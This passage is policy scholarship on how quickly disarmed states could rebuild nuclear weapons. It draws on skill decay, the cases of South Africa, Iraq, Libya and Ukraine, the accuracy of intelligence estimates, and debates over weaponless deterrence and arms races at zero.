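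The numbers give this worry some support. Dennis says that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapon designer, and that only about 50 people had reached that level even at the height of the Cold War. A commission cited by Ford reported that in the late 1990s, 34 per cent of scientists and engineers in the weapons complex were over 50, compared with 20 per cent nationally. About 60 per cent of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65. If the United States had stopped all weapons work then, most of its designers would have reached 65 within fifteen years.

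Recruitment also gets harder. During the Cold War, talented scientists came to the laboratories because the work was difficult and seemed vital to the country. Ford's interviewees doubted they could persuade such people to spend their careers preparing for weapons that nobody intended to build. Ford adds that a dictatorship might order its scientists to stay.

Skill can also fade without anyone noticing. The United States paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958, and some of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed remembered that younger colleagues increasingly trusted their computer programs as senior people left. When testing resumed, the results showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many of the weapons. An analyst should therefore be careful about relying on a disarmed state's engineers to say whether they could still build weapons, because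 they may be confident for the wrong reasons.

Ford's interviews help explain which work is vulnerable to a loss of skill, although laboratory staff have an obvious interest in saying that their expertise is precious and needs funding. His experts thought that, years from now, staff who had never made or tested a warhead might barely be able to rebuild the current American ones quickly and reliably. They did not say this of simpler weapons, and one asked him, "Are you trying to rebuild an F-22 from scratch? Or just a biplane?"

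### Peacetime delay and crisis speed

The United States took fourteen years in peacetime to remake one component that it had already made in large numbers, though it had built its first bombs from scratch in three years during World War II. The peacetime figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a government could rebuild its weapons if it thought its survival was at stake.

A government in a crisis could avoid many of the delays Los Alamos faced. It could waive safety rules, as Ford suggests a president might, and call people back from retirement. If it was rearming openly, it could run a nuclear test instead of spending four years certifying a core without one. It could also choose an old, heavy design with more room for error. The time needed also depends on preparation. In 2002 an official panel found that the United States would need two to three years to get ready for a nuclear test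 and said this should be three months to a year, so the panel evidently thought most of the wait was due to policy.

But urgency can't remove all the delay. The Fogbank team had a deadline and a budget, and made what Ford describes as almost heroic efforts, yet it still finished late, and partly by luck. More money does not help much when nobody understands what is wrong. Hurried and unpractised staff are also more likely to have accidents, and an accident could deprive a small programme of its only workshop.

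Designers in a disarmed state would probably lose their skill faster than American designers have, because the United States never disarmed. When it cut spending in the early 1990s, it protected its design laboratories at the expense of its factories, on the grounds that "the body will die without a head". Its designers kept working on real warheads and had some of the world's best computers. A disarmed state's factories might do no worse than the American ones, which were already closed or out of date.

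### From lost skill to added months

MacKenzie and Spinardi were right that history cannot supply a single number of months, but an analyst can still get a range by comparing a practised team with a beginner. For each job in a model of the project, the analyst estimates how long both would take, and then how much of the practised team's advantage has gone:

time = practised time + share of skill lost × (beginner's time − practised time)

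The table uses the earlier example of a disarmed state, in which a practised team needed 6 weeks for weaponisation work and a new team needed 30. Obtaining the material took 10 weeks and final assembly another 4. With all its skill intact, the state needs 14 weeks, because the weaponisation work is finished before the material is ready. The ranges for the loss of skill are invented, assuming that most of the staff are still at work after five years, that many have left after ten, and that hardly any remain after thirty, when someone who was 35 at the closure is 65. The last column applies the same losses to the 88 weeks that a former weapon state might save in the model by Harney and colleagues.

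| Years since the work stopped | Share of skill lost | Total time (weeks) | Added months | Added months, Harney's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10–30% | 14–17 | 0–0.7 | 2–6 |
| 10 | 25–60% | 16–24 | 0.5–2.4 | 5–12 |
| 30 | 70–100% | 27–34 | 2.9–4.6 | 14–20 |

In the simple example, a small loss of skill causes no delay because weaponisation still takes no longer than the 10 weeks needed for the material. With larger losses, the delay grows quickly. The last two columns differ by a factor of four or more for the same losses, so the analyst's estimate of how long a beginner would take matters at least as much as the rate of forgetting.

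The percentages are the weakest part of the method, but evidence can narrow them. Analysts can count how many of the old staff are still of working age and check whether the civilian industry employs people in similar jobs. They can also check whether the state recently made its own weapons or only maintained old ones. Ford notes that Russia kept remaking its warheads while the United States only maintained its existing ones, so the two would start losing skill from different levels. A state that occasionally had its old teams practice, in work that an agreement allowed, would lose much less skill than the table assumes.

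The range should also be wider for two reasons. A rebuilding state could take longer than a beginner, as Britain's slow copy of the American bomb shows. A step could also fail for reasons nobody understands, as happened with Fogbank. An analyst should state this second risk separately, for example as a one-in-five chance of a further twelve months, and not average it into the estimate. The same applies to the risk of a hidden stock of material.

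The right end of the range to plan on depends on the government's purpose. Governments that want time to stop a disarmed state from rebuilding should plan on the low end, which assumes a simple design, recalled staff and no unexpected problems. A government that relies on being able to rebuild its own weapons in response to another state should plan on the high end, which allows for such problems. Prudent governments with these different purposes will therefore use very different figures for the same country.

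## What past cases of disarmament show

No disarmed state has ever rebuilt nuclear weapons, so nobody can check an estimate of how long it would take against a real case. None of the few nearest cases involves a large arsenal that the state had built itself. South Africa built six weapons and is the only country to have given up weapons it made itself, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020). Iraq and Libya gave up programmes that had not yet produced a weapon. Ukraine gave up thousands of warheads, but the Soviet Union had made them.

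Analysts can still use these cases to check their assumptions about a state's material, plants and staff, because inspectors often learned later what the state actually had.

### South Africa after the weapons

President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of South Africa's weapons on 26 February 1990. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts six finished weapons and a seventh that was partly complete, which is why some accounts count seven. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections of South Africa, Iraq and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had secretly dismantled all seven by 1991.

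South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos record in *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*. De Klerk did not admit that the country had once had nuclear weapons until 24 March 1993, so inspectors had been checking its uranium for eighteen months before its government told them.

The announcement surprised few experts. According to SIPRI, most analysts in the 1980s had assumed that South Africa had a weapons programme, and the first official sign of one was the hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that it declared in 1991. The Wilson Center describes an earlier CIA analysis that found no "clear" capability to produce highly enriched uranium. The same analysis judged it likely that South Africa had been preparing a series of nuclear tests before outsiders discovered its test site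 in the Kalahari desert.

According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA's member states asked the agency in 1991 to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by confirming that the declared material is there. Checking that it is complete is much harder, because they have to satisfy themselves that there is nothing else. In an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, people who worked on the case recall that other governments also wanted assurance that the weapons programme was over.

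Kelley says that the IAEA's accountants were well able to check how much material South Africa had produced, but that the agency lacked the expertise to verify the development and destruction of the weapons. South Africa had already taken the weapons apart and destroyed most of the records. A handful of people handled the weapons verification, relying on visits and their hosts' cooperation. According to South African History Online, South African officials gave the agency thousands of pages of documents to help it reconstruct how much material they had made, and the IAEA confirmed the dismantlement on 19 August 1994.

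Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. Without the lost records, South Africa would need longer to rebuild nuclear weapons, but outsiders also have less information for estimating its breakout time.

### Weeks, years or never

South Africa kept its HEU. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that each South African weapon contained 50 to 60 kg. In 2002 the country still had 450 to 600 kg. If all of it was weapons grade, it would have been enough for seven to twelve more weapons of the same kind, at least as many as South Africa had dismantled.

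The methods described so far give very different answers for South Africa at about that time.

| Method | What it takes into account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA conversion time | HEU in store, with all workshops ready | Up to 3 weeks to metal components |
| Harney and colleagues' model | HEU metal in hand, but no other work done | 4 years to six weapons |
| The same model for a former builder after ten years | As above, less 88 weeks of tasks, with 25–60% of the skill lost | About 2.7–3.3 years |
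| Jo and Gartzke's index | Industry, power supply, uranium and research reactors | Not fully capable |

The first figure is almost certainly too short, because South Africa no longer had a weapons production line ready to use the uranium. Four years is probably too long for a country that had already built six weapons, especially if it was in a hurry. The third row uses invented percentages for the loss of skill, so it only illustrates how an analyst could take experience into account.

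Jo and Gartzke's index produces the strangest result because it does not require fissile material. Sagan traces its approach to Stephen Meyer's earlier list of ten indicators. Meyer could not count a country's explosives and electronics specialists directly, so he looked at whether the country made or assembled cars and made radios or televisions. Jo and Gartzke kept that indicator.

North Korea provides a check on the index. Jo and Gartzke's data for 2001 show it as lacking the full capability to make nuclear weapons, although it had already separated plutonium from reactor fuel. It tested a weapon five years later. The same data place Trinidad and Tobago closer to a weapon than North Korea, even though Trinidad and Tobago had no uranium and no experience with research reactors.

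Jo and Gartzke wanted to explain which states start weapons programmes. A broad measure of industry may be useful for that, but it does little to show how soon a state with stored highly enriched uranium could finish a weapon.

### Material that other governments took away

Kelley distinguishes disarmament, giving up the weapons, from denuclearisation, which also means getting rid of the military plants and nuclear material. South Africa disarmed but kept much of its material. In 1994, the United States secretly flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet weapons. Libya also had to give up its nuclear materials, including even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride.

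The IAEA did not choose between these outcomes. Its rules allow any state that complies with its safeguards agreement to hold weapons-grade uranium. Other governments decide whether to press the state to do more, which Kelley says depends on how much they trust it. The most trusted disarmed states may well therefore have the shortest breakout times. That might be acceptable while the trust lasts, but a change of government could end that trust much faster than anyone could remove the uranium.

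Libya had much less to build on. It agreed to give up its programme in late 2003, after the invasion of Iraq. A. Q. Khan's network had helped it with centrifuges and had also supplied drawings and instructions for a weapon, which surprised Western intelligence agencies. Because the IAEA largely lacked weapons experts, two inspectors with security clearances from nuclear-armed states read the documents and then looked for any capability to build the device. Kelley calls the programme a failing one. Libya had a design and foreign equipment but could not turn them into a working programme, so a list of its purchases would have made it look much closer to a bomb than it was.

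### Iraq's two errors

US intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. In a study from before the 1991 Gulf War, also among the documents the Wilson Center describes, the CIA found "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on nuclear weapons, though it thought such an aim was consistent with Iraq's ambition to dominate the region.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a large secret effort to enrich uranium. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and few people had expected anyone to revive. The inspectors also learnt that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a crash project to build a weapon with highly enriched uranium from its research reactors. That uranium was under IAEA safeguards at the time.

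Dick Cheney, who was defence secretary during the Gulf War, said in an August 2002 speech that analysts had told him Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a weapon. He said it had turned out to be perhaps within a year of one. The one-year figure looks too short, because in 1991 Iraq still had neither enough fissile material nor a settled design. But the programme was bigger and further along than outsiders had believed.

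The inspectors spent the next few years dismantling it. Getting the HEU out of the country was unexpectedly difficult, partly because environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste. The inspectors left in 1998 and did not return for four years.

In October 2002, while weapons inspectors were still out of Iraq, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within several months to a year if it obtained enough fissile material from abroad. If it had to produce the material itself, they estimated that it probably could not make a weapon until 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it saw no persuasive evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and it declined to project a completion date.

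The dissenters were right. By early 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively in the hope of delaying an invasion, and Kelley says the IAEA thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reached the same conclusion in 2004. It found that Iraq's ability to rebuild a nuclear weapons programme had steadily decayed since 1991, as its scientists and engineers moved to other work.

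The estimate of 2007 to 2009 was wrong mainly because it assumed that Iraq had begun a serious effort in 2002, which it had not. The agencies allowed between four and seven years, and the model by Harney and colleagues gives a little over four years for a state that already has a prototype centrifuge process. Their range might therefore have been reasonable if Iraq had begun such an effort.

The shorter estimate, that Iraq could make a weapon within a year of acquiring the material, is harder to defend. Iraq would have needed a capable weaponisation team, and the Survey Group found that it had been losing this kind of expertise. The agencies knew who had worked on the programme in 1990 but seem to have given too little weight to how much those people had forgotten. Analysts could easily make the same mistake about any disarmed state.

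The first error contributed to the second. Because analysts had missed a hidden programme once, they were reluctant to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that there was nothing to find. Without inspectors, they had little that could have changed their minds. Iraq made this worse by being deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran, as *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) notes. Political pressure for a war probably also played a part. One of Kelley's lessons is that other governments may refuse to accept a successful denuclearisation, and Iraq is the obvious example.

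### Ukraine and the claim of months

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, as well as many shorter-range ones, and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. In October 2024 the German newspaper *Bild* quoted an unnamed Ukrainian official as saying that Ukraine could have a first bomb within a few weeks of an order. The next month *The Times* of London reported on a briefing paper claiming that Ukraine could make a simple plutonium device within months. Oleksii Yizhak, who worked at a state research institute, wrote the paper, but a private think tank in Kyiv published it. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied that the country was developing nuclear weapons or intended to acquire them.

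The paper relied on about seven tonnes of plutonium in the spent fuel of Ukraine's power reactors. That is nominally 875 significant quantities, but Ukraine has no reprocessing plant and sent its last highly enriched uranium abroad in 2012. Even by the Oak Ridge laboratory's optimistic figures, Ukraine would need four to six months to build a simple reprocessing plant. It would have to complete the rest of the weaponisation work in the same time.

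Ukraine also lacks much of the advantage a former weapon state would normally have. Its factories built missiles for the Soviet Union, but Soviet warheads were designed and produced mainly in Russia. *The Times* reported that Western experts thought Ukraine would need at least five years to build a weapon and a means of delivering it.

Ukraine could therefore just conceivably build a first device within months if every job went as fast as anyone has suggested, but it is very unlikely to produce a usable weapon that quickly. It would also have to take the fuel from reactors under IAEA safeguards during a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour that was watching closely. The claims appeared while Ukraine was pressing for NATO membership, so, like the shortest estimates for Japan, they may have been meant partly for a political audience.

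### How often intelligence agencies were right

One bad estimate does not show how reliable such estimates usually are. *Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, is the best-known attempt to find out. It compares American estimates with the actual progress of 16 of the 25 states that appear to have tried to build nuclear weapons. The 2006 conference version, *Misunderestimation*, reported that the United States had overestimated states' progress much more often than it had underestimated it or got it right.

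Koch reports in *Weapons grade*, an article for the University of Chicago's magazine, that in 2010 Montgomery counted overestimates for nine of the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery blamed existing policy for many of the mistakes. He observed that American warnings about North Korea had become more alarming as relations between the two countries worsened.

Some of these judgements may need revising. Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had a programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, but in November 2010 North Korea showed a modern centrifuge plant to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker. If North Korea no longer counts as an overestimate, the share of overestimates falls to half. Iraq is also hard to classify in a count by country, because US agencies both overestimated and underestimated its programme.

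Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion after several years in government archives. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, he calculated that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while agencies in continental Europe were wrong about half the time. He found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, though Iraq in 2003 was a major exception.

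The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because Montgomery counted countries and Bollfrass counted estimates. Suppose an agency reports correctly for nineteen years that a country has no weapons programme, then misses the start of one in the twentieth. It was right 95 per cent of the time, but it failed if judged by whether it detected the start of the programme. Governments worried about breakout need to know how often agencies are right about the few countries that do try, so the high success rate is less reassuring to them than it sounds.

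American analysts improved with experience. Between 1957 and 1966 they made close to 200 assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, and nearly 80 per cent of those that can be tested were right. Most of the mistakes came early, when the analysts wrongly thought that seven countries intended to build weapons. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* repeats the calculation using a different scholar's judgement of which states were seeking weapons, and the share that were right falls only to about 75 per cent.

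### Forecasts in months

These three studies mostly concern whether a state was seeking a weapon or how far it had got. An estimate of breakout time also has to give a duration. Very few published forecasts of that duration can be tested, because most have the form "within a year of a decision" and can't be checked if the state never makes that decision.

According to Bollfrass's reconstruction, India's scientists formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and carried out a test in May 1974, between 16 and 29 months later, depending on when in 1972 they began. The table compares that interval with what foreign agencies had forecast.

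| Forecast | Finish line | Time given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department, 1964 | First test after a decision | 1–3 years | 16–29 months |
| Britain, July 1965 | First test after a decision | 12–18 months | 16–29 months |
| United States, April 1966 | First test after a decision | Within a year | 16–29 months |
| United States, August 1972 | First test after a decision | A few days to a year | 16–29 months |
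| United States, October 1964 | About a dozen bombs for aircraft | By 1970 | Deliverable weapons around 1990 |

The first estimate was about right, although Bollfrass thinks it understated the technical difficulties India faced in 1964. The other forecasts for a first test were somewhat too short. The forecast for an arsenal was wrong by about twenty years, mainly because India was in no hurry to build one. It is also unclear which starting date to use for the arsenal. Bollfrass dates India's commitment to nuclear explosives for military use to 1980 and its decision on an arsenal to 1989, so the same weapons took either ten years or about one.

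The record on warning time is worse. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' notice of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale one underground, but it added that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice and probably hide the preparations for some time. In 1974 neither Britain nor the United States gave any warning of India's test. Both had assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. British analysts had thought it possible, but removed that judgement before sharing the assessment with their allies.

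Argentina began secretly building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and British and American assessments did not mention it until Argentina's president announced it in November 1983. Apparently only about a dozen people in the country knew of the entire project. The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981. A former Argentine official recalled that an American diplomat had asked to see the site after satellites photographed it, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything and sent him away without letting him talk to anyone. Argentina probably never intended to build a weapon, but a state that did could have used those five years to work toward one.

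In 1974, US intelligence estimated that an Argentine crash programme would take close to a decade. Nobody can say whether that estimate was right. Ten years later, the agencies still expected progress towards separating plutonium and missed that Argentina had abandoned much of its programme.

Bollfrass also found that agencies were more likely to overestimate a country if they thought it was in a nuclear race with a rival, and most states that gave up large arsenals would have such a rival. Agencies were also less accurate about large and complex nuclear programmes, even when they collected more information. A disarmed United States or Russia would have a far bigger nuclear industry than South Africa, Iraq or Libya had, so estimates for it would probably be less reliable than the record for smaller countries suggests. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to improve estimates,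 even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants.

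## How the estimates were used in the debate over zero

Governments and scholars have argued about rebuilding times for almost as long as they have argued about abolishing nuclear weapons. Some have wanted the times to be short, so that a state that cheated would soon face rivals that had rearmed too. Others have thought short times dangerous, because any serious crisis could start a race to rearm. Both sides could accept the same estimate for a country, so a more accurate figure would not have settled the argument.

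### Those who counted on quick rebuilding

The US government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed that an international authority control nuclear energy and run the plants that could produce bomb material. The authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, so the report recommended spreading the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, so the first seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage", in the words Ford quotes. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, where it failed.

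Jonathan Schell, an American journalist and disarmament campaigner, revived the idea in *The Abolition* (1984) without the international authority. He argued that since nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, that knowledge could deter cheating. A state that built an arsenal would gain nothing, because its rivals would build theirs too. He called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". The abolition agreement would let states prepare to rearm, up to a fixed level of readiness.

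Later writers used the term "virtual arsenal" for such a deliberately maintained ability to rebuild. In 1993 Roger Molander and Peter Wilson, of the RAND Corporation, wanted the major powers to be able to rebuild large arsenals within months. In 1997 Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on virtual arsenals, proposed that states take their weapons apart and store the pieces.

| Proposal | What states would keep | What they would rebuild | How soon |
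|---|---|---|---|
| Schell, 1984 | Fissile material, trained workers and plants ready to start | Presumably a small force | Weeks |
| Molander and Wilson, 1993 | A few real weapons and the ability to produce more | Many hundreds, perhaps one or two thousand | Months |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Missiles, warheads and fissile material, stored separately | A few dozen | Days or weeks |

None of these states would start from a purely civilian industry. Molander and Wilson's states would never quite reach zero, and Mazarr's would only have to reassemble existing parts. The larger target also requires either a very big factory or a store of old parts. American factories at their Cold War peak could have made enough plutonium cores for several hundred weapons within months. At the 80 cores a year that Congress now requires, making cores for 500 weapons would take more than six years.

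American governments have acted on a milder version of the same reasoning since the 1990s, when they began to keep spare warheads in storage as insurance while reducing the number in service. In 2007 Ford, then a US official, said the ability to rebuild might be needed to help deter breakout from zero. In 2010 the Obama administration said better factories would allow it to keep fewer spare warheads. Reversibility can also make disarmament more acceptable to people who doubt that it will last. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A case for arms control* describes the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon as a friendly sceptic who says states could redeploy dismantled weapons if circumstances required.

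India and Pakistan provided something like a trial of weaponless deterrence. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. He thought there was very little difference between an assembled weapon and one that a state could assemble in a few days. The two countries stayed in roughly this position for several years without a nuclear war, which is mildly encouraging, but the arrangement ended in 1998 when both openly became nuclear-armed states.

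### How long one state would be armed alone

Schell's argument depends on how far the second state would lag behind the first. Suppose that A and B are rivals that have both disarmed. A begins to rebuild, and B begins as soon as it detects this. B then finishes after the detection delay plus its own rebuilding time, and until then A is the only one with nuclear weapons:

time A is armed alone = detection delay + B's rebuilding time − A's rebuilding time

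If A needs 3 months to rearm, B needs 4, and B detects A's effort after 1, A is armed alone for 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 months. The table varies one or more of these times, all given in months.

| Situation | A needs | B needs | B starts after | A is armed alone for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is one month slower | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal times | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B is two months faster | 4 | 2 | 1 | None: B finishes 1 month before A |
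| Both take years, B is one month slower | 36 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Both take years, B is a third slower | 36 | 48 | 1 | 13 |
| B notices only when A has a weapon | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A kept a hidden weapon and now reveals it | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If both states need the same time to rebuild, the gap between them equals the detection delay, whether rebuilding takes three months or three years. But long projects probably differ by more than short ones. If B always takes a third longer than A and the detection delay is one month, raising A's time from 3 months to 3 years lengthens the gap from 2 months to 13.

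Rebuilding times don't cancel out if B gets no warning. If B notices nothing until A announces a finished weapon, A is armed alone for the whole of B's rebuilding time. The same is true if A hid a weapon when it disarmed. B's only protection against a hidden weapon is the ability to rebuild fast.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was in effect an attempt to bring the gap close to zero. If one country's army seized a nuclear plant, the other countries would notice at once and would have similar plants to seize. But countries would still have differed in expertise, since in 1946 only the United States had a working weapons laboratory. Even Britain, with its Los Alamos veterans, later needed five years to build its own bomb.

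The formula also assumes that B starts rebuilding the moment it detects A. If B's government argues for 3 months first, A is armed alone for 5 months instead of 2. Wilson doubted that anything short of an extraordinary threat would lead an American president to restart weapons production if doing so would set off nuclear programmes around the world. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, thought governments might avoid finding a violation because admitting it would force them to act. He cited the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars. If Wilson and Kay are right, the delay between the first evidence and the decision to rebuild could easily be longer than the difference in rebuilding times.

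### What a state could do in two months

A state that was the only one armed for two months would have few weapons. Suppose state A finishes its first weapon in month 3 and makes two more each month after that. It has five when state B finishes its first in month 5, and it may not have tested any.

Perkovich and Acton doubt that such a state could achieve much. They argue that nuclear weapons have so far helped their owners deter or defeat attacks, but not take and hold territory. Other governments would isolate the violator, threaten its small force with conventional missiles and aircraft, and rebuild their own nuclear weapons if they had to, which would soon end its advantage.

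The United States is the only state that has ever held nuclear weapons alone, from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. It used two bombs against Japan, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. A government might therefore hold back even when it has years to act. But the United States had just won a war and was under no immediate threat, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a government losing a war would do.

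B's government would have to assume that A's weapons worked even if A had not tested them. A state can choose a simple uranium weapon that it trusts without a full test, and most countries' first tests have succeeded, although North Korea's in 2006 was much weaker than it had announced.

The damage five weapons could do depends on the target. Perkovich and Acton note that a few could threaten the existence of Israel, and that the loss of London might seem nearly as final to Britain. The United States would survive as a country, but they expect that it too would consider the loss of "only" one or two cities intolerable. The same short gap could therefore be acceptable to a large state but not to a small one.

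The political scientist Kenneth Waltz worried about a quick conventional attack in the period before other states had rebuilt. An aggressor could seize some territory, such as Hamburg in a scenario from the Cold War, and then wait. By the time the victim had nuclear weapons again, it would have to threaten nuclear war to recover one city, and might not be believed. Some of the American weapons experts whom Ford interviewed similarly worried that an aggressor could plan a war short enough to end before its victim finished rebuilding. The danger in that case depends on whether the victim's rebuilding time is longer than the war, and hardly at all on whether the aggressor is armed first.

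Two months therefore looks too short for a state to dominate the world, but it could be long enough to blackmail or defeat a small neighbour. It would also be long enough to attack B's plants before B finished its first weapon.

### The race to be first

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape deterrence theory, considered this danger in a 1962 article and returned to it in 2009. He wrote that in a world without nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." If a major war began or seemed about to begin, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild, so it would start rebuilding too, either secretly or as an open warning. The first to finish could force the others to give in, or could destroy their plants. States would prepare for this in peacetime, with drills, target lists and plans for rearming at a moment's notice.

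The formula for how long A is armed alone assumes that B can keep working on its own weapons once A has them. If A attacks B's plants in month 3 and sets B back by 6 months, A is armed alone for 8 months instead of 2. A therefore has a strong reason to attack as soon as it can. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack A's plants even earlier with conventional bombs and missiles. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany planned to win its main battles before Russia had finished mobilising, so a decision to mobilise was practically a decision to go to war.

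The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave a similar warning in a 1960 book. He thought that a state with a big lead in rearming might convince itself that attacking its opponent would do the world a service by ending the arms race before the balance of terror returned. But in the same book he wrote that the ability to rearm quickly could be especially valuable under an arms control agreement, and in the 1980s he argued that it would make breakout unprofitable.

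Kahn could hold both views because he was thinking about different numbers of existing weapons. If each side still has 500 and one turns out to have hidden another 10, the balance changes by 2 per cent and the other side has time to build more. If both sides are supposed to have none, the side that hid 10 has a monopoly. The ability to rebuild quickly adds to the security an existing arsenal provides, but at zero it has to replace the arsenal. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, likewise concluded that a few states with modest arsenals would be more stable in the long term than virtual arsenals alone.

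Schelling's objection applies whether or not states deliberately prepare to rebuild, since any industrial country that once made weapons has some ability to make them again. Short rebuilding times make the problem worse. A government that sees suspicious activity has almost no time to ask for an explanation or an inspection if its rival could finish in three weeks, but it has time for both if the rival needs three years. Slower rebuilding would not remove the reason to be first, however. Perkovich and Acton add that a government might start to rebuild merely to show its resolve in a crisis, much as governments have moved troops to a border, and that its adversary might respond by racing to catch up.

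### Attempts to make the race safer

Mazarr thought it very unlikely that states would adopt a policy of launching weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford sees little basis for this confidence, because a state losing a war might ignore its stated policy. Bruce Blair, a specialist in the command of nuclear forces, argued that the first weapons to return to service would stabilize the rest of the race to rearm. Ford replies that if weapons ready for use are so stabilizing, it is hard to see why states should give them up. Blair's argument might still apply to the later stages of a race, but the danger is greatest before both sides have their first weapons.

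A better answer would be to make the plants hard to destroy. Schell thought weaponless deterrence could work only if no attack could destroy a state's capacity to rearm, and he suggested dispersing the production plants once rearmament began. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought states could bury the plants in deep tunnels.

Ford points out that a state would have to protect much more than its factories. To destroy a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to find and hit the submarine. If the warhead is in pieces in one place, the missile is in another and the submarine is tied up in port, the enemy need only destroy one of them, or the port itself. Inspection makes this worse, because inspectors would need to know where the rebuilding plants were to check that nobody was using them, and a well-informed enemy could then find them too. Perkovich and Acton likewise object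 that, under Schell's plan, an enemy could strike before the plants had dispersed. Even Mazarr conceded that states might have to give up some safety from attack to get better verification.

Missile defences could shorten the period in which a lead is useful. Suppose B can reliably stop A's first four weapons. On the invented schedule, A gets its fifth weapon in month 5, when B finishes its first, so A has no useful lead. Schell favoured such defences because he expected a cheat's small, secretly built force to face a large defence that its owners had tested openly. But A might have defences too, and B would then need many more weapons before it could threaten A. The German political scientist Harald Müller suggested keeping each country's defences much smaller than the combined missile forces of everyone else. As Ford notes, that would help only if the violator expected the others to act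 together.

Another idea is to give every state the same level of readiness. Mazarr thought that differences in speed were perhaps the most serious problem with virtual arsenals. To remove them, states would need comparable weapons factories, warhead designs, missiles, crews, safety rules and ways of making decisions. Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores a year than the United States. Mazarr also feared that dictatorships might move faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups could slow the work. Each state would have an incentive to improve its speed in secret, for example by designing warheads that were easier to assemble or by hiding finished parts. Ford finds it very hard to imagine an agreement that could prevent this.

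The estimates are also far too uncertain to show whether two states match. Suppose analysts think that A needs 3 to 9 months to rebuild, that B needs 4 to 12, and that B would detect A's effort and start its own after 1 to 3. A could then be the only armed state for as long as 12 months, or B could finish as much as 4 months before A despite starting later. Published estimates for real countries often have wider ranges than these, so analysts could not reliably say which of two rivals would win a race. The nine states that now have nuclear weapons form 36 pairs. Many of these pairs are not rivals and would not need to match, but several would.

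Roger Speed, an American analyst, proposed in 1994 that states should avoid the need to rebuild by handing their last weapons to an international force under the UN Security Council. A violator would then never be the only one with nuclear weapons. Perkovich and Acton think it implausible that any nuclear-armed state would give up control of its weapons. Some governments would fear that an international body might use them, while others would fear that it never would and so could not deter anyone. Agreeing to the force would also take so much trust between states that they would probably have little need for it.

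Ford concludes that weaponless deterrence would be unstable, expensive and hard to verify, but that rejecting it would be premature. Many states will gain some ability to build weapons as enrichment and reprocessing technology spreads, whether or not the nuclear powers disarm. Weaponless deterrence should therefore be compared with the available alternatives, including today's arsenals, which have serious risks of their own. This standard is reasonable, but it leaves weaponless deterrence as the least bad option in a world that has already reached zero, which is a weak reason for eliminating nuclear weapons.

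### Faster detection and slow governments

If other governments could stop a violator before it finished, they would not need to rebuild their own weapons. Perkovich and Acton concluded in 2008 that better inspection alone would not be enough for this. Iran's secret enrichment programme was revealed in August 2002, which they considered timely detection. But the Security Council did not pass its first sanctions until December 2006, almost four and a half years later, and by July 2008 Iran had still not complied.

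They accept that the Council would probably act more quickly in a world at zero if a state took material for a weapon. Iran's programme was at an early stage in 2002, and governments may have moved slowly partly because they thought they had years to respond. Four and a half years is therefore a poor forecast of how long the Council would take in an emergency.

But a violator might need very little time after its first detectable step. Perkovich and Acton describe a worst case, much like the one behind the IAEA's conversion times, in which a state completes all its other work before it touches any nuclear material under inspection. It might then need only days or even hours to finish. China made its first core in one day. Even a decision to respond, made within days, might come too late, and air strikes would work only if the attackers knew where the workshop was.

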